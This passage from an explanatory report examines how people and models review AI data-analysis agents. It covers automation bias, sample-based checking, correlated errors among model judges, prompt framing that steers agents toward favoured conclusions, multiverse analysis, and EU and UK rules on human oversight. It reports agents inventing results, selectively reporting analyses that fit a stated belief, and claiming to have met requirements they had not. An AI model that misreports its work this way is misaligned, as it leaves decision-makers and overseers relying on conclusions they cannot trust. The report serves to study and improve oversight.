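Errors could be harder to catch in data work than in these web tasks, because many participants checked an answer by repeating the task in their own browser, and a reviewer can seldom redo a data analysis in four minutes. But they could also be easier to catch, because a data agent leaves code that a reviewer can rerun on the same data, while a web page may have changed by the time a reviewer checks it.

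### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an AI-assisted labelling task. They were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

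*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. With wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating in only 19.8% of cases, down from 79.7%. Very experienced readers did better, but their rate still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

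*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much smaller effect among medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue. The experts abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the mammogram figures, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right. These experts had also made their own estimate before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less likely to follow wrong advice.

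The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that motivation matters too. Several of the studies that found automation bias used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did work like their own. The mammogram result is a reason not to rely too heavily on this difference, but the review does suggest that somebody who will use the shop's count should check it.

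### More outputs than people can check

Reviewers can't find errors in outputs they don't review. *Putting Agentic Analytics to Work*, by MIT Technology Review Insights, surveyed 400 senior data and technology executives in July and August 2026. Only 24% said they could evaluate all the insights their agents produced. Most decided case by case what to review, giving priority to risky outputs or reviewing when they had time. Snowflake, which sells a data platform, publishes the findings on its website and has a commercial interest in them. The 24% figure also reflects executives' beliefs about their own organizations, which nobody has checked.

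Alteryx (2026), which sells analytics software, says that data analysts spend an average of 3.7 hours a week checking and correcting AI outputs, based on a survey of 700 analysts by the research firm Coleman Parkes. At the pace of the web study, just under four minutes per answer, that is enough to check about 57 answers, with no time left to correct them. At the same pace, checking all 1.2 million queries that Uber's agent handles each month would take nearly 500 people working full time.

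So organizations check a sample. Suppose their agents produce 1,000 outputs and 50 contain errors. Reviewers check 30% at random and catch 60% of the errors they meet. On average they meet 15 errors and catch 9, so 41 remain:

$$50 \times (1 - 0.30 \times 0.60) = 41$$

In this example, limited coverage lets more errors through than limited skill does. Perfect reviewers who checked the same 30% would still leave 35 errors, while ordinary reviewers who checked everything would leave 20.

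A clean sample is less reassuring than it sounds. If a share *p* of all outputs are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers check 300 random outputs and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, assuming they miss nothing. If they catch only a share *d* of the errors in the *n* outputs they check, the limit rises to roughly $3/(nd)$. With *d* at 60%, the same 300 checks only show that the rate is probably below 1.7%. Smaller samples provide very little evidence. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and checks 30 outputs has a 40% chance of finding none, even if 5% of outputs are wrong.

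To estimate *d*, an organization can slip outputs with known errors into the review queue. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, so a useful estimate requires more than 20 planted errors. These should be copies of real errors from past work, because artificial errors gave misleading results for the spreadsheet software.

### Can a second model review instead?

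In the MIT Technology Review Insights survey, 29% of executives said that automated evaluation by agents was already their main method of review, and 53% expected it to be within two years. A model can check every output cheaply but may still miss most of the errors, as the verifier did when it approved 87% of the investigators' wrong answers.

One reason is that models make the same mistakes. If the errors of *k* reviewers have an average correlation of *r* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the group is worth only about

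$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

independent reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once.

Asking the same model again is a weaker check than asking a different one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unknown quantity. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was about 0.59. If that held for any number of models, together they would be equivalent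 to at most 1.7 independent ones. Larger models also make correlated errors in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

It isn't clear how much a company gains by using a reviewing model from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, and so do more accurate models. The study of Fermi problems found no clear difference between models from the same family and others. Using a different type of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized scoring model.

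Agreement between answers is weak evidence that they are correct, because they can share the same errors, but disagreement can still be a useful warning. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited a confidence score that their company attaches to answers about databases. The original score combined many checks and withheld 49.0% of correct answers on the Spider benchmark. They replaced it with a simpler rule. GPT-5.1 answers each question five times, and the system shows the first answer without a warning only if at least three of the other four agree with it and none of the remaining checks fails.

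The new rule withheld only 8.8% of correct answers. The error rate was 4.3% among the answers it showed without a warning, compared with 7.4% among all answers, although another language model graded the answers. An answer from a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made it even easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Agreement among models can't reveal a fact that none of them has access to. Venkat and Anjali illustrate this with a question about how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. Five runs could easily agree on 2, the number of rows that name the state, but the true answer is 213. Staff stopped filling in the location column years ago, and the state is now part of each site's code.

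A company should test the particular model it plans to use as a reviewer on work with known errors, because models have differed widely in how many they catch. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts from published documents and asked a model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all 40 cells that the researchers had put in the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers as evidence that those cells were correct. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), 20 models looked for 12 planted errors in a simple spreadsheet. The weakest found 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

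Models can also miss oddities that people notice. *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs* (2025) describes a model that was good at rejecting illogical formulas but accepted examples where the formula worked and the table around it made no sense. People rejected those examples.

Ordinary software is better than people at checks that can be written as rules, because it can apply a rule to every row, while people may stop checking once a process looks reasonable. RADAR, Yan and colleagues' system for rejecting faulty operations, made fewer silent errors than the agent DS-STAR, even though it left fewer tasks without a delivered answer (24, compared with 84). But it did little about wrong choices of data, which resemble the planning errors that the spreadsheet programs missed.

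### Designs that help

Listing an agent's assumptions makes some errors easier to find. Participants in the web studies liked the lists, and some used them to catch mistakes. One said the list made it clear that the agent had chosen the most common dog breed when other breeds were possible. With the usual display, people had to read a long trace to discover such a choice.

The ticks beside the requirements were probably less helpful. The interface showed a green tick whenever the agent reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, even if it had not, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks made people overconfident. A tick should record the result of a separate test. For example, a tick beside "test accounts excluded" in the shop's report should come from a query that looked for test accounts in the final data and found none.

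Explanations that list each step separately can help reviewers notice simple mistakes. Virk and Liu tested this format in a second survey with 18 people. Eight of the nine who saw only the steps noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten who read ordinary paragraphs. When the explanation also gave two alternatives for every step, only four of nine noticed. The alternatives were often technical and may have distracted people from an obvious fault, although reviewers who saw them found more flaws on four of the other tasks. The groups were too small for either result to be firm.

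Reviewers also do better with intermediate results designed for them to read. Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *More Than "Means to an End"*, describe HACHI, a system that helps doctors build a model to predict brain injuries from clinical notes. It shows them each concept it has found as a plain question about the patient. The doctors saw that "brain bleed" weighed heavily in the predictions. That information only became available after the test whose result the model was supposed to predict, so the model was relying on the result itself. The team removed the affected cases and started again. Each round of review took one to two hours.

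A doctor would have struggled to find that fault in hundreds of lines of code, but knew at once what "brain bleed" implied. For the shop, a similar intermediate result might be a list of 20 customers the agent counted as active and 20 it left out, with the reason for each. The evidence for HACHI comes from its own developers, who had no comparison group.

Reviewers can like an interface without finding more errors. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a timeline that lets analysts follow and redirect a long-running data agent. Users gave it 87 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. In the web studies, the new interface made people more confident, but they caught errors at the same rate as before. A company should therefore also measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch with such a tool.

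The strongest check is often to compute the answer again without looking at the agent's work. Gu and colleagues give an invented example in which two analysts, one using a spreadsheet and the other writing code, both find that customers returned two products. A third analyst gets five from an AI and accepts its explanation until he compares results with the others. For the shop, somebody in finance could write a query from the director's specification before seeing the agent's query or count. That means doing the work twice, so it only makes sense for important figures. A quicker version is to write down a rough expectation first, as the tissue experts did.

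A company can also direct its reviewers to the riskiest outputs. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 outputs are high-risk, because they use new tables or support large decisions, and contain 30 of the 50 errors. With the same 300 reviews, the company could check all 200 and a random 100 of the other 800. The reviewed outputs would contain about 32 errors instead of 15, and reviewers would catch about 19, leaving roughly 31 undetected instead of 41. The errors they caught would also tend to be more expensive.

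This only works if the company has judged the risks correctly, so it should keep the 100 random checks. If reviewers find several errors in them, the low-risk outputs need more attention. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and find none, the error rate among those outputs is probably below 5%, which could still mean 40 wrong answers.

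## Which analytic choices and conclusions call for human judgement?

Reviewers look for errors, but careful analysts can reach different conclusions without making any. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The estimated odds of a red card for players with dark skin ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for players with light skin, with a median of 1.31.

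The 20 to 9 split makes the teams look further apart than they were, because two nearly identical estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The question can also be read in more than one way. It could mean how often each group gets red cards, which needs no adjustment. It could also mean whether a referee would treat two otherwise identical players differently, which requires adjusting for things like position, because some positions involve more fouls.

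When teams analyse the same data and disagree, the reasons are often hard to work out afterwards. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Auer and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams tested one claim about immigration and social policy and disagreed even on the direction of the effect. According to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), the choices the study's organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in results.

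These two questions may be unusually contentious. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, describe a broader test, in which at least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 published studies. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Analysts who gave their own expertise a high rating agreed with the original no more often than the rest. All the analysts had seen the published study, which may have drawn them towards its answer.

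### 4,946 analyses by AI

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran the same kind of experiment with agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They fixed the *estimand*, the exact quantity to be estimated, so that all the agents would answer the same question.

| Data | Hypothesis | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| The football records | Referees give more red cards to players with dark skin | Difference in the probability of a red card, after adjustment |
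| A randomised trial with programmers | AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer | Ratio of average time with AI to average time without it |
| American election surveys | People who watch more TV news hold policy views closer to the ideology they claim | Strength of the link between TV news and the mismatch |

The agents ran on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent chose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, then stated whether its analysis supported the hypothesis. Bertran and colleagues varied how the prompt framed the task. A separate agent, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, audited the full log of every run. It rejected runs for faults such as invented results, the wrong estimand or no measure of uncertainty, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%).

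| Framing | Instruction to the agent | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | No view on the hypothesis | 23% |
| Positive | Expect the data to support the hypothesis | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Maximise the support by any means | 57% |

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the negative framing and the strongly confirmation-seeking one by 34 percentage points on the TV question and by 66 on the programming trial. Bertran and colleagues don't specify whether these figures include rejected runs, but they report that auditing narrowed the gap without closing it. The share differed only modestly between the negative and positive framings. On this evidence, a sales director who mentions that she expects the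 discount to work distorts the result much less than one who asks the agent to find proof that it does.

The spread came from ordinary decisions. On the TV question, the agents differed in how many variables they adjusted for, which type of regression they used, how they calculated standard errors, and whether they pooled surveys from different years. Even among the runs that passed the audit, some estimates were positive and others negative. On the football question, the choices included how to handle the rarity of red cards.

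### Why the audit left a spread

The auditor judged whether each analysis was sound, and a sound analysis can still be unusual. If one agent adjusts for customers' ages, another doesn't, and both give a good reason, both analyses pass. If somebody runs many such analyses and reports the most favourable, that one can pass too.

The arithmetic of selective reporting is unforgiving. If a discount has no effect, a test at the usual 5% threshold will still find one 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is

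$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true chance is lower, but agents have made the attempts very cheap. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that a run of about 100 analyses took 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

Miao and colleagues also found that a stated belief can be enough to steer an agent. They told some agents that immigration strengthens support for the welfare state and others that it weakens that support, then asked all of them to analyse the same survey rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses and reported one of the 100. The two groups' average estimates differed in the direction of their beliefs, and the gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views. The agents still disagreed when random shuffling had removed any real link from the data, though by less than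 half as much.

In the first round, the agents' beliefs made almost no difference. The gap between agents with opposing beliefs grew as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they chose which analysis to report. For example, two agents got similar negative estimates. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated its estimate as evidence, while the one with the pro-immigration belief suspected that differences between countries had produced the result and decided to look within countries instead. The bias is hard to see because both responses are defensible.

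This conflicts with the modest effect of belief that Bertran and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Miao and colleagues required 100 attempts, which gave a belief more opportunities to affect the result. They also compared the sizes of estimates, whereas Bertran and colleagues counted verdicts.

Expert readers didn't catch the bias either. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged each of 40 analyses, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). They saw a summary of the method, much as readers of a published article do, and often disagreed about which analyses were acceptable. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reported analyses.

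### Fixing the plan in advance

If the director approves an analysis plan before anyone sees the results, nobody can choose the method because of the answer it gives. Bertran and colleagues tested how much a written method narrows the range of results. They gave AI agents the documented method of one of the human teams that had analysed the football data, and let the agents depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the choices the team had not written down mattered little in that case.

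Someone still has to choose the plan, and an advocate of the discount could write a biased one before seeing any data. Someone also has to decide what to do when the data don't fit the plan. If the website was down for a week in August, dropping that week may be sensible, but whoever decides should not know which way it moves the result. A single plan also doesn't show how much the other defensible options would have changed the answer.

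### Running every defensible analysis

A *multiverse analysis* runs all the defensible combinations of choices and reports the whole range of results. The shop's eight counts of active customers were a small one. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, automated the method for ten published management studies:

1. An agent lists the choices in the study and the options for each.
2. Another agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid, and names the significance test to use, before any new estimate exists.
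3. A third agent runs the combinations that the ratings allow.
4. A fourth checks the code and can block the results until someone fixes the faults.

The median cost was $56 per study. For one study, all 216 versions of the analysis found an effect in the same direction as the published one, but the median effect was about half as large. For two other studies, no version produced a significant result that supported the published conclusion.

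These shares depend on what the agents count as valid. When a model from another developer repeated the whole process, its ratings matched the original ones on 66% of the options that both had listed, and its overall verdict matched on six of the ten studies. One study's conclusion survived in none of the versions with the original agent's choice of test, but in 38% with the second model's choice. Another study's conclusion survived in 10% of the original agent's versions and 46% of the second model's, because the second model did not include an adjustment for a trend that the original agent had adjusted for in every version.

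The share of analyses that support a conclusion doesn't settle whether it is correct, either. One study's conclusion held in 91 of 192 versions of the analysis, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the event that was supposed to have caused it.

Miao and colleagues summarise a multiverse in one number, the *m-value*. It measures how extreme a reported result $t_0$ is among the results $T$ of the other acceptable analyses of the same data:

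$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

Suppose there are 200 acceptable analyses of the shop's discount, and only four give an effect at least as large as the reported one. The m-value is then $2 \times 4/200 = 0.04$, and a reader should ask why the analyst chose that version. Of the human teams' analyses of immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% that random choice would produce.

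A low m-value doesn't show that a result is wrong, because the best analysis may be one that few agents try. Models also tend to use the same methods. In a separate experiment, Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude agents analyse trading in an American investment fund. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used the year-on-year changes that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of similar questions. The wording of the task may have encouraged this, but a multiverse of the agents' results would still have left out a method that most of the human teams considered reasonable.

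A person therefore has to approve the list of options, ideally without knowing how each one affects the result. Balaji and colleagues designed their system for this. It extracts the choices from the agents' code, including any that the written reports don't mention, and shows reviewers how the agents differed but not how each option changes the result. The director could do the same on a small scale by deciding how to treat refunds before she sees the count each treatment produces.

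### Disclosing the prompts

Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should also publish the exact prompts. The prompts would show if the user had asked the AI to find proof, but not how many runs the user discarded. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) shows that two agents can reach different conclusions from the same task and data, so readers also need the log of every run. A person then has to judge whether the prompts were worded fairly, which can be difficult when a prompt contains pages of business background.

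The shop could also test whether the prompt steers the conclusion by running the question several times each with the director's wording, a neutral prompt and a prompt worded to imply that the discount will fail. If the conclusion changes with the wording, the data leave more room for interpretation than any single report would suggest.

### Choices that evidence can settle

In the same trading experiment, the agents had to say whether trading volume had grown. Those that measured it in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be true if share prices rose. A broker that charges per share would care about the number of shares, while one that charges a percentage of the value would care about the dollar volume.

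Gao and Xiao then showed each agent the five top-rated reports. 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. This looks like imitation, since nothing in the data favours either measure. More discussion among agents would not have settled which measure to use unless they knew what the analysis was for.

Other choices have an answer, or come close. Suppose the shop offers the discount to everyone in one town and to nobody in another. The test may include 2,000 customers, but anything else that differs between the towns, such as a rival's sale, affects all the customers in a town together. A calculation that treats them as 2,000 separate trials will overstate how certain the result is. The shop has a record of how it assigned the discounts, and statistical theory then rules out some methods. One of the ten management studies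 had this problem. Its result went from highly significant (p < 0.001) to not significant (p = 0.15) when the agents allowed for the level at which the treatment had been assigned.

Many choices have a part that evidence can settle and a part that it can't.

| Choice | What evidence can settle | What someone must decide |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure success | Whether the data record orders, profit and complaints accurately | Which of them matters for this decision |
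| Which customers to include | Who received the offer, and when | Whose behaviour the shop wants to change |
| How to treat unusual orders | Whether a £5,000 order is a typing error | Whether the result should reflect rare but real bulk orders |
| How certain to be before acting | How often a given threshold leads to each kind of mistake | How bad each kind of mistake is |

### What does a wrongful ban cost?

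The last row of the table has an exact form. Suppose a fraud model gives a customer's account a probability *p* of being fraudulent, and the shop must either ban the account or leave it open. A ban on an honest customer costs *C*. Leaving a fraudster's account open loses *L*. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of a ban is $(1-p)C$ and the expected cost of doing nothing is $pL$. The shop should ban the account when

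$$pL > (1-p)C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If missed fraud costs £90 and a wrongful ban costs £10, the threshold for banning an account is a fraud probability of 10/100, or 0.10. If a wrongful ban costs £60 instead, the threshold is 60/150, or 0.40. Suppose a shop has 1,000 accounts that each have a 25% chance of being fraudulent. With the same data and model, it bans them all at the lower threshold, including about 750 honest customers, but bans none at the higher one, leaving about 250 fraudsters active.

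A model can do this calculation instantly and can estimate part of *C*, such as the profit from the orders a banned customer would have placed. The customer's own losses are harder to include, because a lost gift-card balance or a missed birthday never appears as a loss in the shop's accounts. Argo-Bench, for example, counted only the lost revenue. Someone has to decide whether a pound of harm to a customer counts as much as a pound of lost profit, because sales data can't determine that.

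The formula also depends on the probabilities being right. If accounts with a score of 25% are fraudulent only 8% of the time, even the lower threshold would ban accounts that should stay open. Whether the probabilities are right is a factual question that the shop can check against past cases.

Suppose the shop can also pay £9 for a human check that always finds the truth. With *C* at £60, checking costs less than leaving the account open when $90p > 9$, and less than a ban when $60(1-p) > 9$. The shop should therefore check every account for which *p* is between 10% and 85%. With *C* at £10, a check is never cheaper than the better of the other two options. Real reviewers miss things, which makes checking less attractive, but whether it is worth paying for still depends on the value the shop places on a wrongful ban.

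### When does a finding show a cause?

A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but the data record only what happened. If customers who used a discount code spent more than others, the discount may have led them to spend more, or keen shoppers may be more likely to look for codes.

Adjusting for other variables can help or harm an analysis. Adjusting for how much customers spent before the offer makes the groups more alike, but adjusting for how often they visited the website after the offer may hide part of the effect, because the discount could work by bringing people back to the site. Both variables are columns in the same table, so to choose between them an analyst has to know what happened first and what could have influenced what. In the management study where all 216 versions agreed on direction, several of the published control variables were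 measured after the policy change, and removing them roughly halved the median effect.

An agent can get some of this from dates and documents, and it can run a *placebo test*, which looks for an effect where none should exist. For example, if customers who received the discount in August had already been ordering more in July, the discount can't explain all of the difference. But passing such a test doesn't prove a cause. The analyst still has to consider whether something else changed at the same time, like a competitor closing, and the shop's tables may not record it.

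Random assignment removes much of the difficulty. The shop withheld the discount from a random tenth of lapsed customers, so the groups should differ only by chance and by the discount. Results from experiments also depend less on the analyst. Aczel and colleagues found that every reanalyst confirmed the original claim for nearly half of the experiments in their sample, compared with fewer than a third of the observational studies. However, the shop's experiment covers only lapsed customers in August and September, so the director has to judge whether its results would apply in November, when rivals may be running their own sales, or to customers who never left.

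### From a finding to a recommendation

Suppose the experiment shows that 12% of lapsed customers ordered again with the discount and 9% without it. An average order is £50 and earns £20 at full price, so a 10% discount cuts the profit to £15. The profit per lapsed customer is

$$0.12 \times £15 = £1.80 \quad\text{with the discount,}\qquad 0.09 \times £20 = £1.80 \quad\text{without it}$$

The discount brought back a third more customers but earned nothing extra. The experiment alone can't determine whether to keep it. An agent that recommends keeping it assumes that returning customers are worth having for their own sake or will buy again, while one that recommends ending it assumes that this season's profit is what counts. The director stated in her specification that the purpose was to win customers back, but she didn't say how much she would pay for each one.

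The agent can help by making the assumption explicit. Let *V* be the later profit from a customer who returns, and suppose that running the discount costs 6p per lapsed customer. The discount brings back three extra customers in every hundred, so it pays if $0.03V > £0.06$, that is, if *V* is more than £2. The report can then recommend keeping the discount if the director expects more than £2 in later profit from a returning customer. Including that figure lets her question it, which she couldn't do if the report only recommended keeping the discount.

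The shop could eventually settle *V* by keeping the discount for six months and seeing what returning customers spend. But the director has to decide on 1 November, and whether to risk some profit to find out depends on how much the shop can afford to lose.

### Are people any better at this?

The evidence mostly supports the objection that human analysts vary at least as much as agents do. Human teams used methods that none of the 150 trading agents tried, and the researchers who studied immigration differed from each other in line with their politics. But when Miao and colleagues measured statistical significance instead of effect size, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was almost nine times the gap between the human researchers.

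The shop could get consistent results by always using the same model with the same prompt, but this can hide an analytic choice that no person made. In the trading experiment, all the agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 measured market efficiency in one way, while 87% of those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used another. A company's figures could therefore change just because it switched models. So the objection is a good argument against trusting one analyst's unrecorded preferences, whether that analyst is a person or an agent. It doesn't weaken the case for asking a person how bad a wrongful ban would be, because that case never depended on people being more consistent.

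It is harder to dismiss the suggestion that a model could learn what the organisation wants. The threshold formula even works backwards. If the shop's staff have usually banned accounts above a probability *t*, their decisions imply that a wrongful ban costs

$$C = \frac{t}{1-t}\,L$$

With *t* at 0.40 and *L* at £90, that gives £60. A model could estimate the figure from a few thousand past decisions, apply it more consistently than the staff did, and show that the weekend team seems to value honest customers half as much as the weekday team does. This would improve routine decisions, and nobody would need to approve each ban.

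But the estimate describes what the staff did, including their mistakes. They may have banned few accounts because they were short of time or didn't recognise the fraud. A model that copies their decisions will repeat those mistakes, as one did with the courier thieves in Argo-Bench. Past decisions also can't show what the shop should do after it has changed its mind, for instance when a newspaper reports that it banned a customer by mistake. The model can show the director the £60 threshold and the decisions behind it. She may find that it is lower than she would have chosen, and she can then change it.

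## When does a law or professional rule require a person?

No general law requires a person to review most internal data analysis. The sales director could ask an agent for the number of active customers, skip every check and end the discount based on the answer without breaking any law on human oversight. Legal duties depend on what a model is used for, what is decided about a person, and who signs the result.

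Other laws still apply to the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to collect personal data only for specified purposes, keep it accurate and be able to show that they do. If the terms of the purchased marketing list don't cover matching it to customer records, a careful review of the resulting figures won't make the matching lawful.

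### Which uses does the EU treat as high-risk?

The human-oversight rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to *high-risk* systems. *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance for individuals, deciding who gets public benefits, filtering job applications, and promoting or dismissing workers. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products can also be high-risk.

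These rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for the listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

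Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its purpose than on its technology. In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a chatbot that answers a benefits officer's legal questions about an applicant's case is high-risk, because its answers influence who gets the benefit. A chatbot that only looks up facts such as the applicant's age is exempt if the officer reviews the information before deciding. A data agent could do both jobs in one conversation. Under the original text of Article 6, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, even if its task is narrow.

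The Argo-Bench task of finding thieves among the couriers would probably count as high-risk, because the list includes systems for ending work-related contracts. The list's exemption for detecting financial fraud applies only to the entry on credit scoring.

### Articles 10, 14 and 26

The Act divides its duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

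| Article | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Provider | Manage the training, validation and testing data: their origin, the original purpose of any personal data, cleaning and labelling, assumptions about what the data measure, bias and gaps |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system |
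| 26, use | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative; monitor the system; keep its logs |

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires much of what a good provenance record contains, but only for the data used to build and test a system. If a lender runs a well-built scoring model on an out-of-date table of incomes, the relevant duty is in Article 26, which requires the lender, as deployer, to check its input data.

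The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. However, for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless the law in areas such as policing or border control treats this requirement as disproportionate.

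Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. They must tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Logs show what the system did, but may not show whether the overseer read anything. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

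### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies now, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

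In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited lenders' ability to avoid this rule by having an employee press the final button. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman known as OQ, and a third party then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

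The Court found that three conditions were met. A score can count as a decision, because that term covers acts that can affect a person in many ways. SCHUFA's processing was automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court therefore held that the score is a decision in itself whenever a bank "draws strongly" on it.

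The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had worked it out. In a later case about an Austrian phone contract, the Court ruled that such an explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

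The ruling did not ban credit scores. The German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, according to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The CJEU also did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". A bank that follows the score in almost all cases relies on it strongly, but it is less clear whether a bank that departs from it in a fifth of cases does. The Hamburg data-protection regulator applied the same reasoning to AI in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), warning that automated decisions must not play a decisive role.

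An agent's ranking or risk label could raise the same problem. If a landlord's staff reject every applicant whom an agent has marked "high risk", the label may count as the decision, even though a person sends the rejection emails.

### What is meaningful involvement?

The UK has moved from generally banning automated decision-making, with exceptions, to permitting it with safeguards, as Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and aren't retroactive. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as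 health records.

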